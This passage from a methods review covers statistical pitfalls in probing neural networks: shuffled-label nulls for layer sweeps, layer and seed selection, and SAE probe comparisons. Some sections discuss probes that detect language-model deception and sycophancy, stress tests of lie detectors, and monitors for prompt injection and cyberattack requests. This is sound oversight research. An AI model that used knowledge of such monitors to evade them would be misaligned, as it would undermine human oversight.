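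The paper therefore compares each trained network with 100 randomised copies, using tenfold cross-validation at every layer. The three tests gave different results:

- For sentiment, with 1,000 film reviews, every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the randomised copies. The later layers came closest.
- For parts of speech, with 500 sentences, only the middle layers of BERT beat the randomised copies. The other layers still contain this information, but much of it is already in the representations of single words that the network starts from.
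- For the latitude and longitude of place names in the small model Pythia-160M, the randomised copies kept the trained word representations. These alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to 38% by the end, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the last layers the difference was clear.

Some problems remain after such tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates estimation error, which includes the effects of small samples and long sweeps, from what it considers the deeper problem that several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well. If two components each carry a full copy of a signal and either is enough to produce the output, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful, whichever one it is. Faithfulness therefore can't distinguish the two circuits, however much data is used.

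### A null distribution for the whole sweep

The tests on BERT and Pythia treat each layer separately, so they do not allow for a researcher who reports only the best one. If 32 layers contain no signal and make independent errors, the chance that at least one passes a test at the 5% level is 81%. A valid test has to compare the winner with other winners:

1. Run the sweep on the real data and record the winner's score, T.
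2. Shuffle the labels, so that no setting can do better than chance on average.
3. Repeat the entire sweep on the shuffled labels, including every probe fit and the choice of the winner, and record that winner's score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times. These B scores are the null distribution, the range of winning scores that arise without any signal.
5. Calculate the p-value, p = (1 + number of null scores at or above T) / (B + 1).

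Adding one to the numerator and denominator keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level for any number of repetitions B. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 repetitions and just under 0.01 for 100.

Picking the best layer raises the score a probe needs to beat guessing. With 50 balanced examples, a probe at a layer fixed in advance needs 32 right answers at the 5% level, and the best of 32 layers needs 36 if their errors are independent. Real layers make similar errors, so the true threshold is somewhere in between, and the shuffled sweeps give it without any assumption about the correlation.

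Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, applied this procedure to a sweep over 29 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, using 45 pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". In each of 200 repetitions, he randomly swapped the "true" and "false" labels within pairs and reran the whole analysis, including the scan over layers. The best layer's AUC averaged 0.588 across the shuffled sweeps, and it was 0.664 or higher in one sweep out of 20. With the real labels, the best layer was layer 16, with an AUC of 0.938. None of the 200 shuffled sweeps scored that high, so p = 1/201, or about 0.005.

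Choosing among layers therefore added about 0.09 to an AUC that should have been 0.5. Subtracting 0.09 from 0.938 would not give the layer's true score, because selection inflates the AUC less when some layers are better than others. The p-value doesn't measure how strong the signal is. On 250 pairs from two harder datasets, Vicidomini found a best AUC of only 0.638 with the same p-value of 0.005. A separate test set or nested cross-validation is still necessary to estimate how well the chosen probe works.

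The shuffling has to preserve the structure of the data. Swapping labels within pairs keeps each pair balanced, as in the real experiment. Every layer must also receive the same shuffled labels in each repetition. Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) explain why in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, a study that probed 48 successive blocks of a protein-folding model for the parts of a protein that bind other molecules. Shuffling separately for each block would destroy the similarity between neighbouring blocks. A test of the highest score would then be too strict, because the highest scores on shuffled labels would be too high. A rule that depends on several neighbouring layers in a row would be too lenient, because chance successes would rarely occur in neighbouring layers.

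One rule for locating where a signal first appears takes the first layer at which the probe beats its shuffled-label threshold for three layers in a row. On synthetic data with 65 stages, strongly correlated neighbours and a weak signal that began at stage 20, the rule gave stage 1. On shuffled labels from the protein model, it detected a signal in 12% to 17% of runs, although the thresholds were set for 5%. Requiring five layers in a row lowered that rate to between 4% and 7% and gave the correct stage on the synthetic data.

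An untrained network can replace the shuffled labels in step 2. The researcher re-draws the network's weights, keeps the true labels, and reruns the whole sweep, so that the best trained layer competes with the best untrained one. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* also uses untrained networks as controls. The choice of null determines what a high score means:

| Null | What it removes | What a significant result supports |
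|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The link between examples and labels | The activations contain information about the label |
| All weights random | Everything the network learned | Training made the information easier to read |
| Trained word representations, other weights random | What the layers learned | The layers add to what the words already provide |

For probes, shuffling takes little compute because the researcher can store the activations once. Repeating a five-fold sweep of 32 layers 200 times takes 32,000 fits of a small classifier. Untrained networks take more compute, since every text has to pass through each new network. A null distribution for steering takes even more. Swapping the two texts in randomly chosen pairs gives a steering vector with no consistent meaning, but a judge then has to grade new responses at every setting. Repeating the free-text sweep by Hundia and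 colleagues 20 times, with its 110 settings and 32 examples, would require 70,400 extra responses.

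## Choosing the layer for a probe

Probing papers often report that a middle layer of a model carries more information about a label than the last layer does. The evidence is usually a sweep over layers, and a lucky score at one layer can produce the same pattern. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* measured the size of this effect by scoring the same sweeps twice, once picking the layer on test data and once on validation data.

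### The same sweeps scored twice

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. An EEG foundation model is a neural network trained on a large collection of these recordings, which researchers reuse for many tasks. The study covered five public models and a sixth that its researchers had built. It compared the two ways of picking a layer on three of its benchmarks, each cut into five-second windows.

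| Benchmark | Task | Training, validation and test windows | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| APAVA | Alzheimer's disease or healthy control | 347, 157, 159 | AUC |
| BCI IV 2a | Which of four movements a person imagines | 2,880, 1,152, 1,152 | Accuracy |
| Lee2019 | Which of two movements a person imagines | 2,080, 520, 2,600 | AUC |

The researchers also tested a copy of each model with random weights. Six models, three benchmarks and two kinds of weights make 36 combinations, or cells. In each cell they trained a logistic-regression probe at every internal stage of the network (12 stages in their own model). Writing T(s) for the test score of the probe at stage s, and w for the winner on validation data, they computed

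reported score R = T(w),

gap G = T(w) − T(output),

selection penalty π = max T(s) − T(w).

The gap is how much the chosen layer outperforms the network's output. The penalty is how much choosing the layer on test data would have raised the reported score.

The penalty averaged 0.034, with a median of 0.017, and reached 0.191 in the worst cell, the model EEGPT on APAVA. In ten cells, both ways of picking the layer gave the same test score. The average was 0.075 on APAVA, compared with 0.016 on BCI IV 2a and 0.011 on Lee2019. Without APAVA, the overall average would be 0.013. APAVA has the smallest validation and test sets, and its 159 test windows come from only four people, so they contain far less independent information than 159 windows from different people would. All 12 APAVA cells also share one split of the data, so an unrepresentative split could have raised all their penalties.

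### Which middle-layer advantages survived

In nine of the 36 cells, the intermediate stage picked on test data scored higher than the output, but the stage picked on validation data scored more than 0.01 lower than the output. For the model LuMamba on APAVA, the difference from the output was +0.006 when the stage was picked on test data and −0.139 when it was picked on validation data.

When the stage is picked on test data, its gap over the output can never be negative, because the output is one of the candidates. A small positive gap is therefore weak evidence of an advantage, and in four of the nine cells the gap was below 0.01. The other cells would have misled readers more. On APAVA, an intermediate stage of an untrained copy of the model LUNA seemed to beat the output by 0.105 when picked on test data, but the stage picked on validation data was 0.023 worse than the output.

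In 11 cells the chosen stage still beat the output by more than 0.01. The largest advantage, 0.202, was for the researchers' own model on Lee2019, where an early stage scored about 0.71 and the output about 0.51. A copy of the model with random weights had almost the same advantage, 0.183, so the advantage came from the design of the network's first stages and not from training. Five of the 11 advantages were in networks with random weights. The researchers therefore recommend plotting the untrained network's curve beside the trained one. They had also used Lee2019 to judge their model during development, so its results on that dataset are less independent than the others.

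### Near-ties in the validation scores

The choice of which network stage to probe is still noisy when it is based on validation data. For LUNA on APAVA, the study found that the gain from training (the trained network's score minus the untrained network's) was +0.011 in one run and +0.104 in another. Several stages had nearly equal validation scores, and a different one was chosen in each run. Choosing the stage on test data gave a gain of +0.040.

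Validation picked a stage for each network in the main run. The stage it picked scored 0.062 below the peak test score for the trained network and 0.128 below the peak for the untrained network. The unluckier choice for the untrained network raised the apparent benefit of training by 0.066, from 0.040 to about 0.106. Re-drawing the random weights adds further noise. Two random copies of the same model differed by 0.030 on average across the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, and by 0.115 in one of them.

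### What the selection penalty measures

The penalty is exactly how much higher the published score would have been if the researchers had chosen the layer on test data. It only roughly measures the regret, which is the performance lost by choosing the layer on validation data, because it also includes the chance inflation of the highest test score. The average penalty of 0.034 is therefore an upper estimate of the average regret.

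By a rough calculation, inflation alone could produce a penalty of about 0.02 on APAVA. If the 159 test windows were independent, half of them came from patients, and the true AUC were 0.9, the standard error would be 0.025. Twelve equally good stages with errors correlated at 0.75 would then have an average penalty of 1.63 × 0.025 × 0.5 = 0.02 and zero regret. The real noise must be larger, since the windows come from four people. Separating regret from inflation would take new recordings, or enough people to choose the best stage on half of them and score it on the other half.

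### How language-model studies pick the layer

Bajwa and Poesio picked a layer of their 32-layer model for each of three behaviours: deception, awareness of high stakes, and sycophancy (deferring to a user's false belief). They scored a difference-of-means probe at every layer by five-fold cross-validation on the training data, keeping each pair in a single fold, and took the earliest layer with the highest average AUC. They did not use the evaluation sets, so the choice of layer could not inflate the final scores.

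| Behaviour | Chosen layer | Cross-validated AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.940 |
| High stakes | 20 | 0.949 |

For deception, every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996. Layers 12 and 13 both scored exactly 1, so the final choice depended on the tie-breaking rule. With about 245 training pairs, such small differences are weak evidence about which of the ten layers is best, and no evidence about which would work on other kinds of deception. At layer 12, the five probes scored between 0.554 and 0.706 on 742 role-play examples in which a character has a reason to lie. Bajwa and Poesio also point out that they chose the layer with one type of probe and then used that layer for all five, which slightly favours that type.

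Taking the earliest of several tied layers can go badly wrong when the validation examples are too easy. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* applied this rule to published probes, using validation examples held out from each probe's own training data, and it picked layers 4 and 5 of 80 for two of them. The wording of the training examples may have given away the label, which can let a very early layer separate them perfectly. The paper chose new layers for these two probes, 22 and 36, on a separate set of role-play lies, and described this as giving the probes an advantage. The change did not always help. On answers that the model gave while playing people with false beliefs, the second probe's AUC fell from 0.470 at layer 5 to 0.196 at layer 36.

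Other studies use more examples to choose the layer. *TRACE* (2026), a method for detecting and reducing harmful output, chose its layer by five-fold cross-validation accuracy on 3,084 to 3,970 responses per class and reused it on a second dataset. The chosen layer was within 0.25 percentage points of the best one for every model and dataset. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, used 4,135 to 20,000 examples per dataset to detect false answers. They ranked all layers by cross-validated AUC, trained a probe at each of the top five, and averaged the five predictions.

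Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used a model's hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict whether the code it was about to write would pass its tests. He had only 444 programming tasks. He used nested cross-validation with 50 random splits, each time choosing among eight layers and five regularisation strengths on 80% of the tasks and testing the chosen combination on the other 20%.

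| Study | Layers compared | Examples behind each choice | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* | Every stage | 157, 520 or 1,152 | Highest validation score |
| Di Cicco | 8 | About 355 | Highest cross-validated AUC |
| Bajwa and Poesio | 32 | About 490 for deception, 2,736 for sycophancy | Highest cross-validated AUC, earliest layer if tied |
| *TRACE* | All but the last four | 6,168 to 7,940 | Highest cross-validated accuracy, earliest layer if tied |
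| Lee and colleagues | All | About 3,300 to 16,000 | Five highest cross-validated AUCs, averaged |

A probe can read every layer and learn during training how much weight to give each one, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a layer. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) uses probes of this kind and tunes other settings on the validation set, such as the learning rate and the number of attention heads, trying about 100 configurations per dataset. On a test of toxic prompts, a simple average or maximum over tokens and layers gave an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 73.5%. Learning one weight per token and per layer raised it to 80.5%, and a larger attention probe reached 84.5%. The datasets have between 7,000 and about 89,000 examples. Learning the weights moves the choice of layer from the validation set to the training set, so a researcher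 with 60 statements would risk fitting the weights to noise.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) used one held-out set both to adjust its probes' confidence and to pick the layer. It used the resulting curve over layers only to make that choice and measured performance on a separate test set.

### When the chosen layer keeps changing

Di Cicco's sweep shows that the selected layer can vary between splits even when the score is stable. Over the 50 splits, nested cross-validation chose layer 30 in 16 cases, layer 29 in 13, layer 33 in eight, and each of the other five layers at least twice. Each of the eight layers had an average cross-validated AUC between 0.873 and 0.878, so almost any of them would have done. The nested cross-validation estimate of AUC was 0.881.

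The layer number means little here. The differences between layers are far smaller than the noise, and the layers chosen most often were at the edge of the range. Di Cicco recorded only layers 29 to 36, so an earlier layer might have done better. His interval of ±0.008 describes variation between splits of the same tasks. With 178 tasks that the model solved at the first attempt and 266 that it did not, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.018, so an interval for new tasks would be roughly ±0.035.

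*BLADE* (2026), a method that stops a reasoning model once it has worked out enough to answer, uses an algorithm to pick four layers for a probe. Over ten runs on the same split, the chosen sets barely overlapped, but the AUC hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the information is probably repeated at many depths, and that the algorithm finds one set that works rather than the only layers that matter. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, the three best candidate layers of each model differed by less than 0.015 on the study's correlation measure, and in several models by less than 0.001.

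Unstable layer choices do more harm when researchers compare models of different sizes. Deeper models have more layers to choose from, and so more chances for one to score well by luck, which can make larger models appear to improve for that reason alone. Acharya and colleagues had this problem in preliminary runs, where they probed every fourth layer and took the maximum. They switched to 12 evenly spaced layers in every model and divided the query words into three folds. For each fold, they chose the layer with the best accuracy on the other two. The remaining optimism was not consistently related to depth, so it could not explain the improvement they saw in larger models. Their procedure takes less compute than full nested cross-validation because it reuses the same fits, but the probes that score the other two folds were trained on data that includes the held-out fold.

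### Fixing the layer in advance

The alternative is to choose a layer, such as the middle one, before seeing any scores. This leaves all the labelled examples for training and testing. Lee and colleagues measured how much probe performance this loses on three language models of about 7 billion parameters and three datasets.

| Layer rule | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
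| Average of all layers | 0.944 |
| Best single layer | 0.952 |
| Average of the five best layers | 0.954 |

The middle layer scored 0.011 lower than the best single layer on average, and 0.016 lower on the dataset where it did worst. Some of that gap may come from selection bias in the best layer's score, though a stricter nested procedure gave an estimate of 0.010 or less for this bias. The average of the five best layers avoids the bias because Lee and colleagues chose the five inside each training fold. It scored 0.013 higher than the middle layer, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a detector that catches 90% of false answers, this improvement removes 15% to 20% of the false alarms.

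A researcher with 50 examples cannot expect the same gain from a sweep. With 25 examples of each class, an AUC of 0.94 has a standard error of 0.036. Even if the scores of two layers had a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of their difference would be 0.016, which is larger than the 0.011 difference itself. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 800 examples.

The EEG results show the same pattern. Test data didn't influence the choice of either the validation-selected stage or the output stage, so comparing their scores is a fair test of sweeping against always using the output. Averaged over the cells of the five public models, the sweep scored 0.003 lower than the output. On APAVA, which has 157 validation windows, it scored 0.011 lower across all six models. The sweep helped on average only because of the researchers' own model, whose output had lost much of the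 signal from its early stages.

That model is also the best argument against a fixed layer, because always probing its output would have lowered the score by 0.2. In Lee and colleagues' results, the last layer was a much worse default than the middle one. The best depth also changes with the behaviour and the model. Bajwa and Poesio's three layers range from 38% to 63% of the way through the same network. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* recommends choosing the layer separately for each model because its curves differ so much in shape between models, although it drew those curves from the test data.

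A layer is fixed in advance only if it was chosen without using the results being evaluated. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) tested whether models can report which of nine sentences an experimenter has inserted into their activations. To follow this ability through training, the paper read every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model at one stage of training) at layer 24, so that a change of layer couldn't be mistaken for a change in the model. But it chose layer 24 after a wider sweep, and it used the insertion layer and strength that gave the finished base model its most accurate answers. Those settings may suit the finished model better than its earlier versions.

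Neither approach helps if the labelled examples differ from the cases that matter. Lee and colleagues took a direction from written pairs of true and false answers, on which probes reached an AUC of 0.943. When they applied the direction to answers the model had generated itself, the AUC was 0.477, no better than guessing.

A few labelled examples that resemble the test data can be more useful than many that don't. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested image classifiers on pictures that differ systematically from their training data. They trained probes on ordinary images and used the unusual ones only to pick the layer. Probing an earlier layer instead of the last one improved accuracy by 7 points on coloured digits and by 20 points on photographs of celebrities, where accuracy was measured on the group of people for whom the classifier did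 worst. Coloured digits and two other datasets had no suitable validation set, so they chose the layer on a random half of the test images and reported accuracy on the other half.

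## Choosing the type of probe, its regularisation and its random seed

After picking a layer, a researcher still has to choose the type of probe, its regularisation strength and its random seed. A new type of probe can look better than older ones just because its inventors tried more versions of it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, designed a test that guards against this and ran it on 113 datasets.

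### Probes built on sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Training pushes all but a few latents to zero on any one token, in the hope that each latent will stand for a single concept, such as basketball or living rooms. The number of latents is the SAE's width, and the average number that are nonzero on a token is its L0. Kantamneni and colleagues used public SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google. They expected a probe to need fewer examples to learn a concept from latents than from raw activations.

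To build an SAE probe, they kept the 16 or 128 latents whose mean activations differed most between the positive and negative training examples, and trained a logistic regression on those. They compared SAE probes with five baselines that use the raw activations at the last token: logistic regression, logistic regression on the principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Each dataset is a yes-or-no classification task, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page. The test sets have 1,945 examples on average and at least 100 each.

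They tried ten values of the hyperparameters for every method. The baselines therefore supply up to 50 settings per dataset, and six SAE probes (three widths, with 16 or 128 latents each) add up to 60 more. The rule for choosing among them depends on the number of labelled examples:

| Labelled examples | How the researchers scored each setting |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 | AUC on the training examples themselves |
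| 4 to 12 | Leave-two-out cross-validation |
| 13 to 128 | Six-fold cross-validation |
| More than 128 | One split, with 80% for training and 20% for validation |

Leave-two-out holds out the fewest examples that can give an AUC. With 128 examples, cross-validation scores every setting on all of them, but with 129 a single split replaces it and leaves only 26 for validation. For a true AUC of 0.85 and balanced classes, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.034 with 128 validation examples and 0.078 with 26. The validation set reaches 128 again only when there are 640 examples in total. At 1,024 examples, the largest size in the study, the validation set has 205 and the standard error is still 0.027.

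### The quiver of arrows

The researchers wanted to know whether someone who already has the baselines gains anything from adding SAE probes. They call their test the "quiver of arrows", with each method as an arrow:

1. Pick the baseline with the highest validation AUC and record its test AUC.
2. Add the SAE probes to the set and pick again by validation AUC.
3. Record the new winner's test AUC and subtract the old one.

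If P is the set of baselines, S the set of SAE probes and w(·) the method with the highest validation score in a set, then

gain = T(w(P ∪ S)) − T(w(P)).

The gain can be negative, because a lucky validation score may lead the researcher to replace a good baseline with a worse SAE probe. If a baseline still has the best validation score, the gain is zero.

Choosing the best SAE on test data would have made SAE probes look better than they are. Suppose that ten SAE probes and one baseline all have a true AUC of 0.85. On a test set of 100 examples, each measured AUC has a standard error of 0.039. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the best of the ten SAE probes will beat the baseline by 1.54 × 0.039 × 0.5 = 0.03 on average, although none of them is better. On a test set of average size, the false advantage is only about 0.007, but it would recur across datasets and so look like a consistent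 pattern.

### Results with plentiful and scarce data

With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, validation picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes to the candidates slightly lowered the average test AUC. The AUC did not change on the other 99 datasets, so the average drop on the 14 was about eight times the overall drop.

The researchers then repeated the test at 20 training-set sizes between 2 and 1,024, and separately at 19 class balances from 5% to 95% positive. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement at any size or balance, though they were chosen on validation data for as many as 40 datasets. With very few examples, most methods had a perfect validation AUC, and the researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE probes. SAE probes therefore made up a large share of the choices at the sizes where they had seemed most promising, but the average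 test score still did not rise. A smaller replication on Llama-3.1-8B gave the same result.

The study's two lead researchers, Subhash and Josh, had earlier published a much more favourable account of SAE probes, in which the probes beat the baselines in 27% of combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. They counted a win whenever the SAE probe had the higher test AUC. A researcher can't benefit from such a win without knowing beforehand that the SAE probe will do better on that dataset, and with 300 test examples some wins come from luck.

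The label-noise experiments had looked better still, with wins on more than 60% of datasets when the researchers flipped a large share of the training labels. In a later post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash and Josh explain that the advantage on some very noisy datasets disappeared once they chose the method by validation AUC instead of taking the higher of the two test AUCs. They could not reliably identify the better method from validation results, and they conclude that the earlier successes were probably due to chance.

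Another misleading result came from a weak baseline. When the researchers let SAE probes take the maximum of each latent over all tokens, the probes' win rate on 60 datasets rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The rate fell to 8.7% when the researchers let the baselines combine tokens too, using learned weights. Other researchers have published positive results for SAE classifiers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, argues that these need not contradict the negative results, because the studies differ in their features, classifiers, baselines and methods of combining tokens.

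Evaluation noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap between SAE probes and ordinary ones. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) compares them on artificial activations whose true features are known. Logistic regression, with cut-offs chosen on 200,000 validation samples, reached an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88.

### Preliminary choices that used test scores

Kantamneni and colleagues used test data to choose the L0 and the number of latents for their SAE probes. They trained probes on all the available SAEs with 1,024 examples, averaged the test AUCs over the datasets, and chose both values from the averages. They acknowledge this as a slight leak. It favours the SAE probes by giving them settings that suit these test sets, but they still lost. The leak is probably small because each choice rests on an average over more than a hundred datasets. For the width, which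 hardly mattered, they kept three values to avoid relying on test data again.

The main experiments used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, so fixing the layer favoured the baselines instead. A commenter on Subhash and Josh's post objected that a concept might be a single latent at some other layer, in which case fixing the layer would hurt SAE probes more than baselines that can combine many weak clues. The commenter suggested adding each method at several layers to the quiver. Someone replied that they agreed in principle but doubted it would make a big difference.

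The researchers also point out that including several SAE probes in the quiver may handicap them, because each extra probe gives validation another chance to pick one that scored well by luck. They therefore compared the best SAE probe directly with the baseline in each condition, with no selection between the two, and the SAE probe still did worse. Some of the known leaks and handicaps favour SAE probes and others count against them, but none looks large enough to hide a substantial benefit.

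### Setting the regularisation with few labels

The quiver study tried ten regularisation strengths between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁵, so neighbouring values differ by a factor of about 13. It counted every label it used for tuning as part of the sample size. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) leaves tuning labels out of the count in some of its results. To imitate an expert who sets the regularisation by hand, it tunes on a separate, balanced pool of examples and plots performance against the number of positives in the final training set. A probe plotted at "five positives" has therefore used more than five, and a reader who has only five should expect a worse choice of regularisation than the one behind the plotted result.

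Choosing latents for an SAE probe can overfit, just as choosing genes before cross-validating can. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this by choosing the latents again inside each training fold while it compares six regularisation strengths. It uses up to 2,000 training examples per class, so its choice is also much less noisy than one based on a few dozen.

A researcher can skip the sweep by fixing the regularisation strength in advance. Bajwa and Poesio used one L2 penalty for all their logistic-regression probes, and one learning rate and weight decay for a probe that learns which tokens to weight.

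A hyperparameter value that suits one type of probe may be wrong for another. In a side experiment on Gemma-2-9B, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* trained a linear probe with the same learning rate and regularisation as its larger probes and got a median AUC of 0.814. Kantamneni and colleagues had got 0.944 on the same datasets by tuning the regularisation of a logistic regression. The Gemini researchers attribute the gap to using settings chosen for probes with at least ten times as many parameters. A comparison between types of probe is fair only if each type gets a similar amount of tuning.

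Even with plenty of data, the ranking of settings depends on the score. A large probe can learn a task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations, so Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, recommend judging a probe by how far it beats a control. One control replaces the labels with random ones, and another scrambles the activations. They ranked more than 10,000 settings for predicting parts of speech with each control. The rank correlation between the two was close to zero, at 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz still regard this as good agreement, because the correlations between accuracy and cross-entropy loss with the same control are just as low (0.06 to 0.18). Their development sets had 22,000 to 33,000 words, so a shortage of examples is an unlikely cause.

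### A hundred seeds per design

The Gemini study compares probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its researchers trained each design with 100 random seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss. The loss is a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. The validation set has 8,283 harmless prompts and 483 attack prompts.

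To see what this selection achieved, they compared the chosen seed with the median seed, the one in the middle of the ranking by validation loss. The results for ten designs also include the seed that did best on the test set, which no one could have identified in advance:

| Seed kept | Mean reduction in test loss | Median reduction | Range over ten designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | 0.008 | 0.003 | −0.003 to 0.031 |
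| Lowest test loss | 0.021 | 0.016 | 0.003 to 0.054 |

Two unstable designs account for most of the mean gain of 0.008. For one design, the seed picked on validation data was worse than the median seed. Picking on validation data captured a little over a third of the reduction that picking on test data seems to offer, but part of the remaining reduction is luck.

The probe's design mattered more than its seed across all the designs, but the two mattered about equally among the good ones. With median seeds, the test loss was 0.064 for the simplest linear probe and 0.025 for the best design according to the paper's text (0.027 in its detailed results). The researchers note that this difference is 13 times the median gain from choosing a seed, and they advise others to spend their effort on the design. But that figure comes from comparing very different designs. The four best designs have median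 losses of 0.027 to 0.031, and choosing a seed lowered their losses by up to 0.006. Unsuitable training settings may also have raised the linear probe's loss here, as they did in the side experiment.

The researcher can deploy the probe trained with the best seed, so any real improvement is useful. But unlike a good layer, a good seed doesn't carry over to another dataset or model. Reporting the best seed's result is therefore honest only if the next user will also train 100 probes with different seeds and pick one by validation.

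### Resampling the whole selection step

An error bar for a single trained probe would leave out the fact that someone chose it from 100. The researchers therefore repeated the selection inside a bootstrap:

1. List the validation and test losses of all the trained seeds of a design.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of 100 seeds from the list.
3. Find the drawn seed with the lowest validation loss and record its test loss.
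4. Repeat many times, do the same for a second design, and count how often the first design has the lower test loss.

The researchers' preferred design, which averages over short windows of tokens and takes the highest average, beat both linear baselines in every comparison and a standard attention probe in more than 99.6%. It won about half of its comparisons with the other leading designs, with 51% against one found by AlphaEvolve, an automated search program, and 48% against a close variant of itself. The researchers conclude that they have found a group of strong designs and would need more seeds or more test data to identify the best.

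They had to modify the method to get error bars for individual probes. The best of 100 seeds appears in 63% of the redrawn sets and wins whenever it appears, and the runner-up wins another 23%. Two test losses would therefore make up 87% of the results, and the interval would be nearly meaningless. Instead, they fitted a smooth distribution to the pairs of validation and test losses, drew new seeds from it 20,000 times, and took the middle 95% of the winners' test losses.

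The bootstrap varies only the seeds, and every redrawn winner is evaluated on the same validation and test prompts. A frequency of 99.6% therefore means that another 100 seeds would almost certainly lead to the same conclusion on these prompts, but it does not cover the uncertainty from a new set of prompts. For the language-model classifiers in the same comparison, which have no seeds to vary, the error bars cover the sampling of test prompts instead.

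### Test data in the design search and the cascade curves

AlphaEvolve generated and scored about 2,500 probe designs. The researchers believe that much of the early improvement in validation score came from lucky seeds, so they trained several seeds per design. The search also scored designs on some long prompts, a type of prompt that the rest of the study uses only for testing. The researchers argue that this did little harm because the resulting designs also did well on a different model and different data.

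The cascade results use test data more directly. In a cascade, the probe decides the clear cases and a language model decides the uncertain ones, whose probe scores lie between two thresholds. The researchers report that passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gives a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. According to the methods section, they set the thresholds on validation data, but according to the results section, they produced the curves by sweeping thresholds and plotting the outcome on test data. They defend this on the grounds that they swept only one parameter.

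The defence is partly right. Neighbouring thresholds treat nearly all prompts alike, so the sweep contains few meaningfully different settings, and the test set has more than 54,000 prompts. But 812 long harmless prompts carry the same weight as 33,132 short ones, so the loss is noisier than the total suggests. A cascade also has two thresholds, even if the plot shows only their combined cost. The sweep includes passing every prompt to Flash, which is the same as using Flash alone, and passing none, which is the same as using the probe alone. The lowest point on a test curve therefore can't be above either of them, so a small dip is weak evidence that the cascade is better. The study's error bars overlap at most points. Choosing the thresholds on validation data and plotting the test error at those thresholds would settle the question.

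The weights in the loss are a setting too. The researchers originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 after seeing very high miss rates. The change moved a standard attention probe, which had missed 92% of long-context attacks, from third place to ninth, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from eighth to first. The paper publishes both rankings, so readers can see how much the order depends on the weights.

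### When validation data differ from test data

The Gemini validation set contains only short prompts, because training and tuning on long ones takes far more computing power. The test set adds long prompts, conversations over several turns and disguised attacks. The attention probe missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of long ones, and one of the new designs raised false alarms on 1% of short harmless prompts but 82% of long ones. Adding more short prompts to the validation set could not have exposed either failure. The researchers made the two sets different so that they would not tune thresholds to the test distribution. This makes the test a fair measure of how well the probes work on new kinds of prompt, but validation may favour the wrong seed or design. They suggest that a better mix of validation data might help them choose a seed closer to the best one.

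Kantamneni and colleagues did not use the quiver in two experiments because the validation data did not match the test data. When they flipped training labels, the validation labels were wrong too, and when they translated the test prompts or altered names in them, the validation prompts stayed the same. In both experiments, they compared logistic regression with one SAE probe fixed in advance and found that logistic regression did better.

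In one of their examples, the task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the ranking of latents changed between English and French translation. The latent that best separated the English validation prompts had an AUC of 1.0 on them and 0.64 in French. The second-best latent in English fell from 0.92 to 0.45, which is worse than guessing. A latent for laboratory equipment, sixth in English with 0.73, did best in French with 0.65. Over the eight latents listed, the rank correlation between English and French scores is only 0.21. Picking the best English latent would still have lost just 0.01 of AUC in French, because that latent happened to come second there.

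Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, systematically measured this kind of agreement for neural networks that predict properties of molecules and proteins. In each run they trained 48 configurations and calculated the rank correlation between validation loss and loss on the data the model would be used on after deployment. They call this rank transfer.

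| Prediction task | What is new at deployment | Rank transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of molecules, five versions | Nothing, or molecules with new core structures | 0.44 to 0.77 |
| Response of cancer cells to drugs | Drugs absent from training | 0.19 |
| Amylase, an enzyme | Mutations at different positions | 0.01 |
| Hydrophobic cores of proteins | Variants that work better than any in training | −0.10 |

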